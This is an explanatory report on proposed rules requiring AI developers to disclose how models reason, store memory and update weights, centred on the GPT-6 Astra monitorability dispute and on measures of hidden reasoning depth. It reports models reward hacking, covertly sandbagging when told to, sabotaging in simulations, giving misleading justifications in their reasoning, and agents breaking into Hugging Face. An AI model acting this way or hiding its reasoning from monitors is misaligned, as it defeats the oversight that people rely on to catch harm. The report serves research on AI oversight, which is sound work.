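# Disclosure rules for AI developers: reporting how models reason, remember and update their weights

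## What would AI developers have to disclose, and why?

Disclosure rules for AI developers would require companies to report how they build and update their models, as well as how the models score on tests. Most of these rules are still proposals. They concern frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Developers would have to disclose whether a model reasons in text that people can read, where it stores what it remembers between tasks, and whether its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, keep changing after release. The subject drew wide attention in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and acknowledged that its written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

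### How a language model works through a problem

Before a language model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer does arithmetic that updates the lists, mixing information from earlier tokens into each one. The arithmetic depends on the weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that are set during training and determine the model's behaviour. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A reply of five hundred tokens takes five hundred passes, and each pass uses everything the model has written so far.

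A model can use its own output as scratch paper. It may well fail to multiply two long numbers if it has to give the product at once. Writing out the partial products first makes the remaining steps easier, because each partial product comes back in as input. The text a model writes while working towards an answer or an action is its chain of thought, or CoT. Early models produced one when a user told them to think step by step. Developers now train reasoning models to do this at length before they answer or act.

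Each pass through a model's layers is a computation, and a model can answer many easy questions without any written working. In latent reasoning, a model works through several steps of a problem in its internal numbers instead of writing them as text. Researchers have built experimental models that do a great deal of this. Some feed the numbers from the last layer straight back into the first, with no token in between. Others send the numbers through the same layers several times before producing the next token, a design called recurrent depth or a looped transformer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a spectrum from models that must write in order to reason beyond a single pass to designs that aim to do without written reasoning.

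An ordinary model retains nothing from a chat after it ends. Its weights are the same as when the chat began, and the next chat starts without any of the earlier text. Developers get around this with persistent memory, which is information that the system keeps from one task or conversation to the next. A simple version saves notes as text and adds them to the model's input the next time.

### The 2025 position paper

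The current proposals grew out of a July 2025 position paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that the chain of thought gives overseers an unusual opportunity to monitor models, and that developers could easily lose this opportunity. Its 41 authors included staff of four competing developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) and of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. They signed as individuals and did not commit their employers.

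Korbak and colleagues argue that if a task needs enough steps one after another, a model has to put part of its working into text. Nearly all frontier models use a design called the transformer, in which information moves up the stack of layers, and sideways from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. Suppose a model has 100 layers and works out something useful in layer 90. Layer 10 cannot use that result on the next token unless the model has written it down. The model can therefore run through only about 100 layers in a row without writing something down, however long the reply is. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens can join 1,000 of these runs into roughly 100,000 steps, but every join is a written token. Models also learn to write from human writing, and by default they use words in roughly their ordinary senses. Korbak and colleagues call this combination, of having to write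 out long reasoning and writing it in ordinary language by default, the "externalized reasoning property".

The argument has practical support. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning beforehand, and an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought can flag this before anyone sees the result. Developers usually based rewards on the final answer alone, so the reasoning could contain things that training had taught the model to keep out of its answers.

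But the property guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and that part could be the harmless part. Some dangerous acts may also need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud, which comes from the model's architecture, from the propensity to do so, which is closer to a habit. They concede that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far depends on each. The distinction matters because a habit can disappear without any change to the architecture.

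*Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* gives four reasons why developers could lose the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning. First, as developers scale up training that rewards only correct answers, nothing in particular keeps the written reasoning readable, and earlier language models trained this way drifted away from readable English. Second, developers may train the chain of thought directly, to make it shorter or more presentable, and it may then reflect less accurately how the model reached its decision. Third, training a model to give answers that please people can also change the reasoning behind them, because the same weights produce both. Finally, developers may adopt architectures that reason in internal numbers, which would have less need, or none, to reason in text. One of the paper's lead authors, in the talk *Chain of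 Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, called this last possibility probably the most worrying.

The 2025 paper's recommendations to developers were moderate. It recommended that they build standard evaluations of monitorability (how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions and outputs) and consider the scores when deciding what to train and release. It also recommended publishing the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. As one example, the paper suggested that a developer who goes ahead with a new architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought might document that decision in the system card. This was the closest it came to recommending that developers disclose facts about a model's design. It made no recommendation about showing the chain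 of thought to users, because public exposure could push companies to train models to write chains of thought that look safe.

Companies took up the part about measurement fairly quickly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of evaluations that December. A month later, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), which described the harm to monitoring as a significant drawback of latent reasoning architectures, at least until other ways of inspecting a model give similar insight.

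### Three groups of design facts

Proposals from 2026 go further and cover design facts, which are facts about how a developer builds, trains or updates a model, as distinct from the model's test scores. The relevant design facts fall into three groups.

A developer would report what form a model's reasoning takes: whether the model writes it out, whether any layers run more than once per token, and whether internal numbers feed back into the model without becoming text. *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, asks for enough public information for outside scientists to tell whether an architecture could let a model do much more complex reasoning without writing it out. It suggests reporting opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can do without an interpretable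 intermediate step such as text. It would also cover internal prototypes that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.

**Where memory is kept.** AI systems currently store memories and communicate with one another in text, according to *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026). Future systems might store memories as internal numbers instead. That would make incidents much harder to investigate, because people can open and search a text file but can understand little from a table of internal numbers. Redwood Research proposes that companies state whether shared memories take this form, and whether agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) pass their internal numbers directly to one another.

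**When and how the weights change.** Developers usually train a model, test it, release it and leave its weights unchanged until the next version. Taylor and colleagues expect that some future systems may keep updating their weights between sessions. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that new learning can overwrite a model's training to refuse harmful requests, because that training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. If that happens, tests from before release no longer describe the model people are using. Developers would therefore report whether the weights change after release, what triggers a change, and what data goes into it.

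The groups have not had equal attention. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators for developers to report, all about the chain of thought and its monitoring. Redwood Research adds memory and communication between agents but does not ask about weight updates after release.

### Design facts and test results

In an invented example, a developer reports that the middle 20 layers of its 60-layer model run four times before each token. This design fact means that the unwritten computation behind each token is 120 layer-steps (40 + 80), twice what the layer count suggests, whatever task the model gets. The developer also reports that a monitor reading the chain of thought caught 90 out of 100 attempts at sabotage. This test result holds for those attempts and that monitor.

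A regulator has good reason to want developers to disclose both the loop and the score. The loop gives the model room for more hidden reasoning, but only testing can show whether the model uses that room, and for what. The score doesn't show whether the model wrote down its plans because it had to or because it usually does. If it was only habit, the next round of training may remove it. Scores are also hard to compare. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different tasks, conditions and metrics, so a score of 90 per cent at one company may not be equivalent to the same score at another.

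Timing also favours disclosing design facts, because the developer knows about the loop before training starts but can measure the score only once there is a model to test. Redwood Research points out that it is cheaper for a company to abandon an insufficiently monitorable architecture early in its research. However, Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* expressly presents its measure as a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without writing it down, so the measure falls short of evidence that a model misbehaves.

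### Who would receive the information

Publication would give everyone the information, including rivals. At the extreme, the *AI 2040 transparency plan* favours making almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs public immediately. A regulator could receive in confidence what a company would never publish, so *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed sending descriptions of architecture and training techniques only to governments, while other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks and safeguards. A third-party evaluator, an outside body with access to test a model or check a developer's claims, could examine the details and report its conclusions without publishing those details.

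Davies and Bearman would give raw chains of thought and the relevant architecture specifications to qualified third parties, such as governments and accredited researchers. They would not release this material more widely because competitors could use it to train their own models, and because chains of thought sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

### What disclosure is supposed to achieve

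Advocates claim three purposes for all this, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The most straightforward reason for disclosure is to help outsiders judge risk. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman recount that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity had it been running. But such a monitor depends on the text it reads, so to judge how far to rely on it, outsiders need to know whether that text still contains the model's reasoning. Taylor and colleagues, drawing on interviews with 25 experts, identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that some of the loss could go unnoticed, because many of the properties that oversight depends on are not routinely tracked.

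Disclosure might also help rivals to coordinate. Delaney, Guest and Araujo write in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that every developer might be better off if all of them kept to readable reasoning, yet each may drop it for fear that a competitor will do so first and get the same performance more cheaply. If each company could see what the others were building, it would have less reason to move early. That is plausible, but disclosure would also alarm companies if it showed that a rival had stopped holding back. Whether developers keep to readable reasoning would then depend largely on what Delaney and colleagues call the monitorability tax, meaning what a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, an online essay, tentatively suggests that latent reasoning will probably prevail if avoiding it carries an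 efficiency penalty of more than about threefold. In the one prominent case so far, OpenAI reported a decline in Astra's monitorability, drew heavy scrutiny for it and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude from this that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough.

The remaining purpose of disclosure is to hold companies to their promises. Redwood Research wants each developer to publish a policy on architectures that could allow more latent reasoning, along with the information outsiders would need to judge whether the company is following it. OpenAI has already promised to report monitorability results in the system cards of its future frontier reasoning models, for as long as such monitoring remains an important layer of its safety strategy, and anyone can check this by reading the cards. The same statement says that OpenAI aims to avoid applying strong optimization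 pressure directly to chains of thought. Because this is a claim about training, readers of a system card can confirm it only if OpenAI discloses how it trained the model and someone outside the company can verify that account.

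## What did the public learn about GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and how?

Most of what outsiders know about Astra's design comes from a leak and one social media post. On 1 September 2026, two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique OpenAI had used to improve the model would also make less of its reasoning visible. The technique was recurrent depth, which means looping some of the model's layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an online analysis from the next day, points out that the article also said OpenAI was limiting its use of the technique to keep the written reasoning legible, a detail that much of the alarmed reaction overlooked.

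Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". The only fact about the design in his post was that the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, has a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI would share more details of the architecture in future.

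The post never mentions loops. In Kahn's account, Pachocki and his colleagues said they had limited the looping, which would amount to confirming it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* (2026) observed that Pachocki had not denied using recurrent depth and had not said what was confused about the reporting. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) said only that OpenAI disputed the report. So when Astra came out, readers had an anonymous source's description of the design and a reply from OpenAI that journalists interpreted differently.

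### What "within a factor of two" covers

The depth of a computation graph is the number of operations that have to happen one after another. In a language model, depth is roughly the number of layers a token passes through, counting repeats. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates Pachocki's statement by supposing that GPT-4 has 120 layers and Astra 180. If GPT-4 did have 120 layers, the statement would be true of any model with 60 to 240 layers.

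A depth of 180 could come from 180 separate layers that each run once, or from 60 layers, of which 20 run once and 40 run four times (20 + 160). Either way, the model gets 180 steps before it has to output any text. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* makes this point in OpenAI's favour, arguing that a 32-layer model looped twice is not inherently harder to monitor than a 64-layer model without loops.

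In the looped model, unlike the other design, the number of passes might be a setting the developer can change. If OpenAI ran those 40 layers 40 times instead of four, each token would go through 1,620 steps with the same weights. Whether the extra steps helped would depend on how the model had been trained, which Pachocki's figure doesn't show.

### What OpenAI published on release day

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, listed the decrease in monitorability fifth among the seven most important things to know about the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) called the decrease "substantial" and devoted a long section to it.

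In the main tests, one model did a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what the first had done, such as whether a planted hint had changed the first model's answer. OpenAI ran the tests on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and varied how much the monitor could see. The score combines how often the monitor catches the behaviour with how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. OpenAI charted these results against the length of the reasoning and gave no single overall figure. It gave exact figures for CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its written reasoning contains.

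| Measure | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Monitorability, monitor sees only the chain of thought | Lower at most lengths; the gap narrows for longer reasoning |
| Monitorability, monitor sees reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |
| Monitorability, monitor sees only actions and outputs | Higher |
| CoT controllability, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% against 16.1% |

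Most of the drop in the first row occurs because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, which often lack the evidence a monitor needs. But in two of the test environments, Astra was harder to monitor even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. OpenAI found that in those environments the planted influence had changed Astra's answers, while the written reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed unrelated to that influence. The improvement in the third row is also less reassuring than it looks, since in one test Astra scored better only because it was worse than Sol at hiding a violation.

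The controllability test pairs an ordinary exam question with an instruction about the chain of thought, for example to write it all in lower case. A high score is a bad sign for monitoring, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to leave things out of it. Longer chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, scored 1.7 per cent within the same range of lengths.

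OpenAI also tested whether Astra could escape detection when told to. It told the model to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberately spoiled answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. In simulated sabotage, a specialised monitor that also saw the model's actions caught almost every case, although OpenAI's production system did not always treat the sabotage as urgent. OpenAI did not find that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. UK AISI's tests, which the card includes, found that Astra could solve far harder mathematics than Sol without writing any reasoning.

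OpenAI argued for releasing the model anyway because it behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. This is evidence of better behavior, but an automated monitor assigned the flags, and a model that is harder to monitor could receive fewer flags for the same conduct.

### What it left out

The card describes how OpenAI made the model in a few short paragraphs. According to the card, OpenAI trained Astra on diverse datasets and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach it to reason before answering. The card does not state how many layers the model has, whether any layers run more than once, how many passes those layers make, or whether OpenAI can change the number of passes after training. OpenAI also promises in the card that it "will not accept further degradation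 of monitoring beyond a limit", but does not define the limit, as Gizmodo pointed out.

Pachocki's next long statement, the 6 September essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), did not include the promised detail either, and contains nothing about layers or loops. It gives three reasons why monitoring was weakening. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and because developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, it is harder to leave the reasoning itself untouched. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, makes models more capable without any written reasoning.

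OpenAI revised the system card several times up to 29 September, but the card's change log lists no additions about the architecture. On 9 September the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka was still discussing "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), and later that month *The Specter Of Neuralese* had to make up a layer count. No fuller account from OpenAI has turned up since.

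Outsiders can do little to fill the gap themselves. OpenAI hides the raw chain of thought from users, which Pachocki says is mainly to protect it from pressure to look acceptable. The company also does not plan to offer a setting that turns off written reasoning, which independent researchers could use to measure what Astra can do without it. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) pointed to one other channel, the Model Report that OpenAI must send to the EU's AI Office because it has signed the EU's code of practice.

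### The fear of a precedent

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, initially called the reported design possibly "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which he led, had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford, policy director of the think tank AI Policy Network, told Kahn the choice was "potentially reckless" and also cited the Hugging Face investigation.

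Several critics worried less about Astra than about what would follow it. According to it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*, Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, did not know whether Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but he worried that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence enormously and destroy monitorability altogether. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, others might. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, which he thought would need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

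How likely rivals are to follow depends on what they would gain from looping, and the evidence conflicts. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, a saving any company would find hard to ignore. The literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* gives less reason to follow. The most heavily looped model it lists averages 32 passes but is fairly small, with 3.5 billion parameters (weights), while the largest looped model makes only two passes. This is weak evidence that deep looping is impractical, because an AI model wrote the summary, the essay's author had not read most of the papers, and none of the systems was close to frontier scale.

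Raschka thought the alarm was overblown. He described a small open model, Nanbeige, that runs a stack of 22 layers twice to get the effect of 44, and he presented looping as little more than a way to reuse layers. That is fair for a model that makes two passes, and it fits Pachocki's claim about Astra's depth. It is a weaker answer to Shlegeris, who was concerned about models that make many more passes.

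Some reporting was confused, as Pachocki said. Kahn's article, for example, describes looped transformers as writing only their final answer in natural language, but Astra also writes chains of thought, which OpenAI scored in its tests. There was little disagreement about the importance of monitoring. Pachocki and several Redwood researchers helped write the 2025 position paper. In his September essay, Pachocki called for safety standards that outside auditors or governments could enforce, and he told reporters on a call that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder.

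### Why the scores could not settle the dispute

Both explanations of the decline predict roughly the scores that OpenAI published. Astra may simply be more capable and need to write out fewer steps, or extra passes may let it do more work between tokens. In either case it would write less, which would leave a monitor less to read.

Raschka favours the first explanation. In 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese version of his article, he argues that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80 per cent more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol is less interpretable. His argument could well account for the shorter chains, but it does not explain why two of the environments remained harder to monitor at equal length, or why controllability rose so much among chains of similar length.

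In the card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for the rise in controllability, and "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training. It also found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. This supports OpenAI's view, because a model's layers normally stay the same throughout such a run. But OpenAI also reports that controllability rose together with what Astra can do without written reasoning, and the card does not say how much of that second gain came from the architecture. Extra depth is an obvious possible cause. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI alignment researcher, went further than the card. According to Gizmodo, he attributed the whole fall in monitorability to greater intelligence and not to architecture. OpenAI may have experiments that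 show this, but it has not published any.

The comparison with Sol is also limited because OpenAI has not said whether Sol loops its layers. Looping could have caused the difference between the two models if Sol has no loops, but is unlikely to explain it by itself if Sol loops its layers as many times as Astra does.

OpenAI could have narrowed the dispute considerably by disclosing a few design facts. If it had stated how many layers each model has, which ones repeat and how often, outsiders could have calculated both models' depth instead of guessing at it from GPT-4's. They could also have assessed the rival explanation, that training had shaped the text, if OpenAI had said which parts of the reasoning had influenced rewards, even indirectly.

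In questions reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could readily run Astra at much greater depth and get better performance, perhaps after a small amount of extra training. He compared this to a dial that is currently set low. To answer him, OpenAI would have to disclose the range of passes it used in training and whether the number can be increased afterwards. The most informative evidence would combine this disclosure with a test in which OpenAI ran the same model with different numbers of passes, prevented it from writing any reasoning, and reported how its scores changed. If the scores barely changed, the ability to add passes would matter much less.

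Greenblatt also wanted to know whether the new architecture makes it natural to increase depth massively in a future training run. The answer is partly a forecast, and OpenAI may not know until it tries.

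## How can hidden reasoning be measured and reported?

A developer can measure hidden reasoning in two ways. It can use the model's design to calculate opaque serial depth, the longest run of computing steps between one readable token and the next. Once the model exists, the developer can also test its no-CoT capability, meaning how hard a problem it can solve without writing out any reasoning. Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 was about depth. UK AISI tested no-CoT capability and found that Astra could do much harder mathematics than Sol without written reasoning.

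### Designs that let a model reason without writing

Looped layers depart least from an ordinary transformer. The model still has to produce a token after the last pass through them, so looping lengthens the unwritten computation before each token but does not normally let it continue unbroken past that token.

A transformer stores some of the numbers it computes for each token so that it can use them when processing later tokens. Normally, each layer can use only what the same layer stored earlier. In one variant, different passes share this store, so an early pass on a new token can use results from a late pass on an old one. Redwood Research points out that the chain of unwritten reasoning then grows with every token, even though the model is producing text throughout.

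In 2024, researchers at Meta described a more radical design called Coconut, which feeds the last layer's numbers back into the first layer. This keeps the information that an ordinary model discards when it reduces those numbers to one token. Coconut can repeat this step many times before it returns to writing words. It was a research prototype, but newer designs use the same idea. The full-bandwidth transformer, proposed in 2026, writes ordinary tokens while also passing along a second stream of internal numbers, so it can carry out a long chain of hidden reasoning while producing readable text.

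Text diffusion models revise a whole block of text repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises it up to 48 times, until the text settles. Each round passes on a readable draft and a list of numbers for every position that people can't read. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. It first put down 9, filled in the reasoning further along the canvas, and then changed the answer to 8, which is correct. An ordinary model can't go back and change a token after writing it.

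### Opaque serial depth

Layers are the easiest unit to start with. The invented model from earlier has 60 layers, 20 of which run four times, so its longest unwritten run is 120 layers, compared with 60 without the loop. If it had no loops but fed its final numbers back into the first layer for 1,000 steps before writing anything, the run would be 60,000 layers.

But a layer is an informal unit. Engineers can reasonably disagree about whether a small operation that rescales the numbers is a separate layer or part of its neighbour, and a complicated layer may involve many more steps in a row than a simple one. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind therefore use a smaller unit. They borrowed it from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem requires.

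A model can be treated as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a fixed function to a single number. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output, so operations that can happen side by side count only once. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two results. In the same way, adding 1,024 numbers has a depth of only ten.

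The paper calculates the depth of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function to the result, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by their weights (one step, because the multiplications happen in parallel), adds the results (two steps) and applies the function (one step). The output unit multiplies and adds, which takes three more steps. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

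To measure opaque serial depth, the analyst marks the points in a computation that people can interpret, such as the tokens in a chain of thought, and finds the greatest depth between one marked point and the next. Depth here means the depth of the shallowest circuit that can compute the same function. The definition excludes circuits whose size is out of proportion to the number of weights, because a big enough lookup table would make any function look shallow. Each written token is a marked point, so a long chain of thought doesn't raise opaque depth above that of a single pass.

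Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released an open-source tool that calculates such a bound. It reads a model's program, which has to use Google's JAX library, and breaks it down into basic operations. About 75 kinds of operation are enough for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, and most have a depth of zero or one. The tool adds up the depths along every path and returns the largest total. It needs the architecture but not the trained weights, so a developer can run it before training.

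| Model | Upper bound by hand | Upper bound from the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

These figures count individual additions, multiplications and similar operations, so they are far larger than layer counts. The tool's results are about 28 per cent higher than those calculated by hand because it analyses the program as written, without the shortcuts a person would find. It takes a few seconds, while a careful calculation by hand can take several hours. Depth grows much more slowly than size. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, and doubling the length of the text it handles would add 20 steps to its 11,662.

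The researchers also tried the tool on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks. The model had 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for any one token. The tool gave it a depth of 4,096, well under half the figure for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than ordinary models with a similar number of active parameters.

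This comparison is rather loose. They ran the mixture-of-experts model on texts of 512 tokens and the Gemma models at their maximum length. That difference matters little (by the hand formula, it accounts for only 128 steps in Gemma 3 12B), but the test model also had just 28 layers. Using the same tool, Engels and colleagues later reported a depth of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and only 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, which is larger and has no experts. The March result may apply only to one test model with few layers, so a regulator could not assume that a mixture-of-experts design is shallow without running the calculation.

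The paper's general formulas are more useful for telling designs apart. For an ordinary transformer, depth grows in proportion to the number of layers and very slowly with the length of the text. For a Coconut-style model, depth grows with the number of layers multiplied by the number of reasoning steps. If a model can read memories that people can't, process them further and write them back, then its number of layers, its width and the length of the text set no limit on depth.

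### What counts as interpretable

Which points the analyst marks can greatly change the measured depth. In DiffusionGemma, the disputed points are the lists of numbers that each round of revision passes to the next. If people can't interpret these lists, the unwritten chain runs through all 48 rounds, and the tool gives a depth of 608,016. This is 28.6 times the depth of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model that Google DeepMind adapted to make DiffusionGemma. If people can interpret the lists, the chain breaks after each round, and the depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B.

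The higher figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds. Scaling it down proportionally gives roughly seven to ten times the sister model's depth, still far above 1.1.

Engels and colleagues tested this experimentally. The model builds each list of numbers by blending its guesses for the token at that position, giving more weight to likelier tokens. When the researchers kept only tokens with a probability above 3 per cent in each blend, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. The model evidently didn't need whatever else the numbers contained, at least for those tests.

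They then looked at the surviving tokens in answers to 800 real user prompts. Even in the earliest rounds, more than 85 per cent were the word that ended up in or near that position, or a word with a similar meaning. Most of the hidden material therefore looks like an ordinary draft. But the result depended on how many tokens they kept. Keeping the eight most likely tokens at each position also preserved performance, but many of those tokens had no obvious connection to the final text, and the researchers could not rule out that some of them carried reasoning.

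DiffusionGemma and its sister model scored about the same on standard monitorability tests, although DiffusionGemma wrote less. In a smaller experiment, however, someone who read only the finished text would have missed part of the model's reasoning. Researchers asked for a number sequence in which the model had to replace certain 3s with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold".

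This is decent evidence for the lower figure in this one model, but it comes from the model's developer, and Engels and colleagues warn against extending it to other models. DiffusionGemma's design pulls the numbers it passes on towards those that stand for real words. A different design, or heavy training that rewards only correct answers, could make these numbers much harder to understand. A company would have to repeat the experiments before reporting "1.1 times" for a successor.

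### Redwood Research's stricter definition

A definition that needs new experiments for every model is awkward for regulation, and a developer would have an incentive to decide doubtful cases in its own favour. In a November 2026 paper, Redwood Research proposes a version called NLS depth, which is based on how the developer built and trained the model. NLS stands for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated, where a node is a point in the computation. What passes through such a node has to meet conditions on where it came from, but people don't have to be able to understand it.

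A point counts as a break in the chain only if the model originally learned to produce its output by imitating material people can understand, such as prose, code or images. The developer must not have added new kinds of output, such as invented symbols or raw internal numbers, and must not have trained the model to use the old tokens as a code for something else. Without the last condition, a company could convert internal numbers into text and straight back again and claim that its model reasons in words. Training must also not pass corrections backwards through the point, as it does between the layers of a network, because that would gradually reshape the output to suit the next stage of the model instead of a human reader.

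Coconut fails these conditions, and so does abstract chain of thought, a method in which a model reasons in made-up tokens with no set relation to human language. Diffusion models qualify as shallow if they pass only ordinary tokens from round to round. DiffusionGemma doesn't qualify because it also passes the extra numbers. Redwood Research considered the DeepMind experiments and still classifies DiffusionGemma as deep, because it expects that techniques for reading a model's internals probably cannot replace a written chain of thought and will probably work less well on larger models.

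The paper tightens the arithmetic too. Every operation takes two 32-bit numbers, the ordinary size for a number in a computer, and produces one. A circuit may have up to 10²⁶ operations. For a standard transformer, the depth then comes to roughly:

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, S is the text's length in tokens, and the logarithms are rounded up. If the invented 60-layer model uses 8,192 numbers per token and handles texts of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps.

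| Invented design | Longest unwritten run in layers | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, no loops | 60 | 5,160 |
| 20 of the 60 layers run four times | 120 | 10,320 |
| Final numbers return to the first layer for 1,000 steps | 60,000 | 5,160,000 |

According to Redwood Research, no open-source model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and depth in such models has grown slowly. Its researchers would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. At that rate of growth, doubling a model's depth by looping equals years of normal progress. They also suggest that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4. In that case, Pachocki's "factor of two" could conceal a two- or threefold jump from one model to the next.

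The gap between text-based reasoning and a scaled-up Coconut is so wide that measurement errors of 20 or 30 per cent hardly matter. Looped models are harder to classify, because their depth is similar to that of ordinary models with a few passes but not with a few hundred. Redwood Research's definition also gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of operations that run one after another but do very little computation, which Redwood regards as a flaw in the definition. Kimi-K3 is also unusually deep for its number of layers, but Redwood thinks its design, which carries a hidden state from token to token, is a real if modest reason for concern.

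NLS depth is settled entirely before training, so it ignores much of what happens during training. If reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, its NLS depth stays the same because the tokens still derive from human language. A company could therefore truthfully report a low, stable depth for a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. Redwood Research deliberately designed the measure this way to keep it precise enough for decisions about which models to train.

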